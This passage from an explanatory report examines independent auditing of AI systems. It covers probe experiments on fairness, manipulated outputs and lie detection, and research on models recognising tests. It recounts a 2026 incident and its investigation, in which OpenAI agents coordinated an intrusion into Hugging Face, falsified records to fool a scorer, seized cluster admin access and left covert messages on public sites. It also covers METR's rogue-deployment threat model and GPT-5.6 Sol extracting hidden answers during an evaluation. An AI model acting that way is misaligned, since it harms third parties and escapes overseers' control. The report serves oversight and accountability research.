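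They measured the probe's success on three tasks for every combination of access, queries and probe size. If two combinations give the same score, the difference between them is an exchange rate, so an auditor could give up some of one resource for a known amount of another and do equally well.

**Fairness.** The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers that answer yes or no, as a system for approving loans might. The probe had to estimate each classifier's fairness gap:

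gap = |share of yes answers in group A − share of yes answers in group B|

The measure of success was the average error of the estimate. For the larger probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, and the main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose an auditor simply compares 50 people from each group, and about half of each group get a yes. The standard error of the gap is then

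√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1

With 5,000 people from each group it would be 0.01, and the auditor would not have looked inside the model at all.

The result for computing power may not carry over to large models. Each classifier had only 865 adjustable numbers while the probes had up to 200,000, and no university will audit a frontier model with a probe hundreds of times the model's size.

**Manipulated answers.** An auditor also needs to know that the answers are genuine. In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

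With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. On average, the model's confidence added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of what the developer actually fed into the model. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

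The value of access depends on how well the manipulation is hidden. In an earlier version, the researchers picked a substitute input without matching the model's confidence, and confidence alone revealed the manipulation almost every time. An auditor with the weights would not need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare the answers. The experiment covers an auditor who sees internal activity but relies on the developer to report it.

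The third task, detecting lies, used four open-weight language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Some prompts instructed the model to answer a true-or-false question honestly, and others instructed it to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

Access mattered most here, but nearly all the benefit came from the first internal layer the probe could use, the one near the output. Adding that layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

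The table gives the AUROC for the largest probes. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to produce each word or part of a word it wrote.

| Model | 100 transcripts, with one internal layer | 3,000 transcripts, with text and log-probabilities only | 3,000 transcripts, with one internal layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
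| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

For Mistral, 180 transcripts with one internal layer gave 0.884, almost the same as 3,000 without it, so adding the layer had about the same effect as using 17 times as many transcripts. For Gemma, the ratio was about 30. For Llama and Qwen, the ratio can't be determined within the range tested, because 100 transcripts with the layer beat 3,000 without it.

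These rates are rough. The 3,000 transcripts came from only about 300 different statements, so a more varied collection might have made data look more valuable. The scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, because the researchers compressed the internal activity before the probe read it to save computing power. A simple statistical classifier given the uncompressed activity of Mistral's layer scored 0.994.

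### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

All these scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on three other kinds. In two of them, a user states a harmful purpose, and the model either denies knowing something it knows or gives a different answer from its usual one. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones.

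Access still helped with some unfamiliar lies. On the denials of knowledge, Qwen's score rose from 0.628 with text alone to 0.870 with full access. But on the changed answers, Llama's score peaked at 0.570 with log-probabilities and fell to 0.492, no better than guessing, with full access. Whenever the probes had access to internal layers, training them on more transcripts also made them slightly worse, on average, at detecting unfamiliar lies.

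The probes had probably learned in part to recognise an instruction to lie, which is present in the training examples but absent from most of the others. An auditor testing a claim such as "this model will not sabotage its developer's work" would face a similar problem, because nobody has a labelled collection of a frontier model's real sabotage. The auditor would have to train on staged examples and hope that they resemble real sabotage, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well the probe would perform.

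In all of these experiments, the researchers could score the checkers only because they knew the right answer, usually from having planted the problem themselves. Planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. The largest models tested were also far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for checkers who see only outputs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test can give the same answers during the test as a model that always behaves well.

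Commercial models showed early signs of this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus once said, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports how well a simple classifier, trained only on a model's internal activity, could tell test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models, so given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it to change their behaviour.

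The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one recent study found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. But an outside evaluator has already declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

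Access to internal activity may offer a partial remedy. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. An ordinary API does not allow that adjustment. The researchers also knew how their model behaved with real users, because they had trained that behaviour. A checker who tried this on a commercial model would find it harder to tell whether the adjustment had revealed the model's normal behaviour or distorted it.

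### What modest concessions would allow

Companies could give university researchers much more access than they do now without handing over their model weights. The experiments suggest which kinds of access would help with which checks.

| Concession | What a university could do with it | Main drawback for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Many cheap queries to a fixed version | Measure fairness gaps and other average error rates precisely | Cost of running the model |
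| Log-probabilities | Notice when the model changes; detect some lies and manipulated answers | They can reveal the model's size and design |
| Plain-text prompts outside the chat format | Search for hidden habits | May help people get round safeguards |
| Activity from one layer near the output | Build better lie detectors | May reveal more about the design |
| Training on a few examples | Find out what the model can do at its best | Could remove safeguards |
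| A search tool for the training data | Look for leaked test questions and the source of odd behaviour | Trade secrets, privacy and copyright |

Log-probabilities look like the easiest place to start. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) investigates whether a single output token is enough to detect a change in the model behind an API. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, so the log-probabilities for a fixed short prompt should shift. They also vary a little even when the model has not changed, so the test has to allow for noise. It would tell researchers that the model had changed, but would not let them recover the old version.

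Outsiders cannot use log-probabilities to confirm that a company is serving the proprietary model it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that the check compares them with log-probabilities from a known copy of the model, which outsiders don't have.

Checkers also need companies to give them enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Taylor's checkers spent 240 person-hours on five models, or about a week and a half of full-time work for a team of four, and still got most of them wrong. Longer evaluations can delay a release, but academics who study a model after its release don't cause that problem and mostly need the company to keep the old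 version available.

Hardware would be a smaller obstacle than it is for training models. Running the transcripts for the main lie detection experiment through all four models took 2.4 GPU-hours, although the two largest models each needed two 80-gigabyte GPUs. For a closed model, the company would run the transcripts and send the researchers the results.

Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would suit universities, in which researchers develop a test on a mock version of the model and data, then submit it for the company to run on the real ones. The weights stay on the company's servers, but the researchers have to trust that the company ran the test as submitted, the same problem as in the manipulation task.

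Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over resources, so a company that refuses to reveal internal activity might offer more queries instead. That would be a good trade for a fairness audit. For lie detection, it would have been acceptable with Gemma but bad with Qwen, and an auditor could not know in advance which of the two a closed model resembles.

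## The 2026 outside investigation at OpenAI

Investigators of a real incident can't check their findings against a known answer, as researchers can when they plant a problem in a model. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, the company's AI agents coordinated an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

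OpenAI then asked three outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether they could become dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and worked on contract for METR. Their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The outsiders' report has 91 pages and OpenAI's has 37 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

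### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their working conditions in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI gave them for running its models.

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is reasonable, though the answer also shifts some of the blame to the test. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs the agents had to break into could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks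 looked for ways to cheat.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also received 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. These entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

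OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation's scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's planned remedies would help. OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using such message boards since May. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between 13 and 19 July, just after the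 cut-off.

On 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR said what it thought a proper investigation needed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises that proposal, which is a useful standard for comparison.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model behind about 5% of the agents |
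| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retrain without parts of the data to find the cause | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

### How the findings changed with the data

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domains. Such a selection can show how agents broke in, but not how many of the agents on the message board joined the attack, because the search favours those that did. The full contents of the message board arrived late on the last day. Wijk and colleagues wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident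 conclusions.

On 3 August the outside investigators asked OpenAI for a broader set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because assembling the data would take too long.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how complete their set of roughly 285 transcripts was. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back to see a larger set.

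This time OpenAI selected the transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board that week. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators again drew 100 random messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and linked six more to a particular agent. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the messages. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%, so "well over" is a slight overstatement. Even 95% would be a great improvement on the earlier 30%.

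Greenblatt later wrote that the investigators' understanding of the incident had "shifted greatly" during the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). After the second visit, they still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message, and could piece together projects involving hundreds of agents. They also learned that a word that kept appearing on the board, which they had taken for a phase of some project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

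The investigation also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as honestly found. Journalists had reported, from the information then available, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but the agents could already produce those answers.

### Records that the agents had falsified

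The agents falsified records in at least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%. These records show a command or result that differs from what actually happened. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents did this to mislead people. The agents seem to have been preparing to fool the scorer.

Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. But their automated search missed at least one case they knew about from elsewhere, and a thorough falsification would be designed to be hard to detect. They argue that if agents had moved on to large-scale falsification, some half-successful attempts would also have turned up. This argument is sensible, but it depends on the same automated searches.

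The message board evidence is open to a similar doubt. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that hosted it, so the agents could have changed or deleted messages first. The investigators thought this unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and had failed in earlier attempts, but could not check because they had no transcripts from those days. The cut-off date therefore weakened the evidence about the week within the investigation's scope, as well as excluding what came later.

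None of the earlier kinds of checking had this problem. A speech recogniser in DARPA's tests could not alter the recordings, because the Bureau of Standards held them. Companies could do something similar by sending a copy of every agent's actions to a system that the agents cannot reach. In this case Hugging Face had its own logs, which agree with OpenAI's transcripts on at least one point, that the agents lost access on 13 July.

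Some of the record is missing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. Wijk and colleagues say their transcripts have gaps partly because resets of the agents' computing environment wiped recent activity, and partly because some transcripts break off early for reasons the researchers did not know.

### An AI reader that had taken part

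Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose the average was only one million. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 330 tokens a minute, so 1,300 transcripts would take

1,300 × 1,000,000 / 330 ≈ 3.9 million minutes

or about 65,000 hours, more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. By the last visit OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, which in principle is enough to read the whole collection in a few minutes.

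The AI readers searched every transcript twelve times, each time for a particular kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote well over a thousand pages about what they found. The investigators did not have time to read all of those pages either, as they acknowledge for several of the searches.

They caught several errors. One AI reader left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues were more worried about bias, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to look again, wrote that the first might have been too harsh,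 because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. According to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation".

The findings on the number of messages and the order of events are more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the AI readers estimated the times from clues. The investigators tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours, and the median error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes. Nobody can test claims about what an agent was trying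 to achieve in the same way, because there is no list of true motives to check them against.

A model from another developer could have reread a sample. It might have made different mistakes, and it would have had no involvement in the incident that could bias its reading. OpenAI would be unlikely to want to send an unreleased model's raw reasoning to a competitor, but it could avoid that by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face had already used an open-weight model to analyse its own logs. Tom's Hardware reports that the company turned to Z.ai's GLM 5.2 after two of Anthropic's models refused the task because the logs contained real attack commands.

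### The cost, compared with a university grant

In recent years the US National Science Foundation has capped its small grants for computer science projects at $600,000 over up to three years, and most of that money typically goes on salaries and overheads. The investigators used $400,000 in API credits alone in six days. That is two thirds of the cap, and more than six times what it would have cost to rent the chips for Carnegie Mellon's rebuild of Whisper. Most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for cloud computing.

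Access was probably a bigger obstacle for a university than money. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on tokens per minute tenfold and switched off the filters that had at first stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing material about hacking. An ordinary customer with $400,000 could not count on either change and would not have had the transcripts.

If academics had had the transcripts, they could have done part of the work with few people. About 41 randomly chosen transcripts (three divided by the failure rate) would have given them a 95% chance of including at least one that an agent had falsified. Each transcript was a million tokens long, so one person could have read the sample in about a year, or a small group in a few months. They would have missed anything that happened in only one or two transcripts of the full set, and they would have finished long after the public wanted answers.

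### Critics and the "excellent precedent"

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but object that the company, with strong incentives of its own, "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". On this view, the terms ruled out a real investigation from the start. The outsiders could describe what the agents did in one week, but OpenAI kept control of the questions most likely to embarrass it, about its training, safeguards and slow response.

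Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said, in Kahn's paraphrase, that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a similar comparison in the Guardian, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, everyone who had examined the OpenAI incident had done so with the company's consent.

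The comparison is fair about power. Aircraft manufacturers do help with crash investigations, because they know the machine best, but the board leads the inquiry and writes the conclusions. At OpenAI, the company set the boundaries and the outsiders helped within them. OpenAI also wrote an account of the wider events, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in which it states that it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

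Wijk and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the critics. They write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders. They say these concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator who could compel evidence would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

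Even so, the investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with raw chains of thought. It also invited them back twice after they wrote in their drafts that the data were incomplete. The additional data made the incident look worse by revealing the falsified records and the extent of the cooperation. A company that only wanted a favourable report could have stopped after the first visit. The investigators' freedom to publish the gaps may also have helped, because OpenAI had to either fill them or let them become public.

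The investigators and their critics are closer than the headlines suggest. The investigators compared the arrangement with what companies usually offer, while the critics compared it with what the public would expect after a plane crash. Cotra has also said that nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. Several governments have begun to write rules on reporting such incidents.

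### What one case can establish

The investigation is good enough evidence to refute a claim that agents under test stay within their task. The agents were instructed to use only the intended method, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack.

The investigation is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators' transcripts cover only those that used the message board. To find out why some agents joined, the investigators would have needed to compare them with agents that did not. OpenAI had the data for at least one such comparison, but outsiders cannot check the result. By Forlini's account, OpenAI's report found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%, which supports the idea that impossible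 tasks drove the agents to cheat.

The investigation also could not find the root cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice asked companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes, but did not explain how to do the analysis. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the chain of events. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but investigating this possible cause was out of scope. One way to test it would be to train a similar model without the collaboration exercises and give it the same tasks, which only OpenAI could do.

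Whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern was also out of scope, but people without any access answered part of that question. In early September a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been leaving each other messages on an obscure German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes what they and others found next, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and traces in a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The researchers needed only a web browser and patience, but they could not learn from public traces what the agents had been thinking or how OpenAI had trained them.

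## Evaluators placed inside AI companies: access, publication and independence

The Nightingale researchers worked after the damage was done, from traces that OpenAI's agents had left on public websites. Safety evaluation is supposed to find such behaviour earlier, which usually requires access to a model while the company is still training it or using it only internally. The last step of the four-step argument is that independent safety evaluation therefore depends on what companies allow. In the autumn of 2026, several companies promised to allow a great deal, and evaluators began working in their offices.

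### Why testing the finished model comes too late

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes such tests from GPT-4 onwards. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside tests of skills such as working alone for long periods, deceiving people, planning laboratory work and hacking.

These tests can find serious problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure how long a software task it could complete, using an API that also showed the raw chain of thought. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The result depended so heavily on how METR treated the cheating that METR could not give a simple figure. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had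 to approve METR's post about the test.

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages on improvised boards for weeks, which nobody testing a model through an API could have seen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and gives three general reasons to start evaluating earlier. First, a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

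Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that the rate at which models showed signs of recognising a test rose from 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess whole training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the company responded to warning signs. If a model started to deceive its graders halfway through training and then learned to hide it, the intermediate versions might show the change.

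Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. But it is hard to dispute his point that outsiders who test models just before release will never test a model the company doesn't release.

### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also answered METR's questions about how they used and monitored AI. The report, published in May 2026, assesses the companies' internal use of AI, whether or not they planned to release the models.

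METR asked whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to remove it. METR expected this to change within months.

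The agents' intrusion into Hugging Face in July fits that forecast quite well. It doesn't prove that METR's method works, because one match could be luck, and the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than set up a lasting operation. Still, METR had published a specific warning about internal agents two months before the public learned of a serious case.

The terms were better than before. None of the four companies could veto the joint report, whereas a month later OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But a company could remove any non-public information about itself from the joint report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to the conclusions about risk.

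Companies could also leave without the report disclosing it, at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether four companies started the exercise or five. If a company with alarming results had dropped out, the report would have been too reassuring.

METR admitted in this report too that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced its choices, including the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. That rule is reasonable, but a university researcher with no company relationships to protect might have applied it differently. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which many readers would most like to see.

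### The September promises

In September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident came out, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and the company soon also spoke of "editorial independence".

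Researchers moved quickly to pin down what this should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators control their own reports. AI companies do not own them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and they can say where they disagree.
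3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

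The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades, and Stephen Casper, who argued that black-box access is not enough. The head of Transluce, a non-profit that OpenAI chose for its programme two months later, also signed. The evaluators who signed had an interest in good terms for themselves, but many of the other signatories are professors with no prospect of working inside a company's offices.

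OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company names four areas for assessment and asks for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because criminals could exploit an unrepaired weakness. The delay is harder to justify for findings about a company's conduct, because nobody can exploit the fact that, for example, its monitors were switched off last March.

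### The fight over publication

The promises about publication soon conflicted with the companies' worries about trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. One person said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

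The worry that evaluators could pass secrets between companies is reasonable. Few organisations do this kind of work, and one that learns in October how Anthropic trains its models could be working inside OpenAI by December. Even without copying a file, an evaluator could save a competitor months by revealing which of two expensive experiments failed. Both companies may also soon sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on their lead.

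But another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect often overlaps with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, if a new training method made models both much more capable and more inclined to cheat, an evaluator could hardly explain the cheating without describing the method.

In their open letter, the evaluators accept redactions in principle but ask for limits on how long they last and what they are for. This seems the better approach, because most trade secrets in AI age quickly. A detail that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in a year, but it would still help a researcher check the evaluator's reasoning. A ban on working for two companies at once would be more damaging than redactions, because fewer evaluators could compare companies and each would depend more on a single host.

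### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

After these promises, the first major report from an evaluator inside a company examined whether AI was speeding up AI development, which outsiders could barely study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

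METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

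METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

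Outside readers can assess the benchmark analysis, since METR gives the range of results and its reasons for doubt, but they can't assess the evidence that most influenced METR, because it is redacted. More readers would be especially useful for that evidence, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

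The best argument for this sort of access comes from METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version, where Anthropic also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

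Anthropic's public statement gave readers the wrong impression, though it was not false and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Testing through an API could not have exposed this. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison, although it had the right to remove non-public information.

The difference could matter for safety decisions as well as for public relations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

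How close METR came to employee-level access is less clear. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, with company computers and desks, and that it would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. By then METR's study had been running for nine weeks and had two left. That may explain why *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) still lists METR's lack of unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models among the study's limitations.

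### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own terms, which readers can compare with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is AI speeding up the company's research? | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How good are the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour? |
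| Staff | About 2.5 full-time equivalents | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can always disclose | Whether redactions occurred and mattered | The conditions and limits of its work | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

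If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times METR's effort at Anthropic. That is also far more time than evaluators have usually had before a release.

OpenAI describes METR's task as looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of it. Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

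Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, read raw chains of thought, and review a large number of transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and the agreement forbids it to publish any results on internal-only models.

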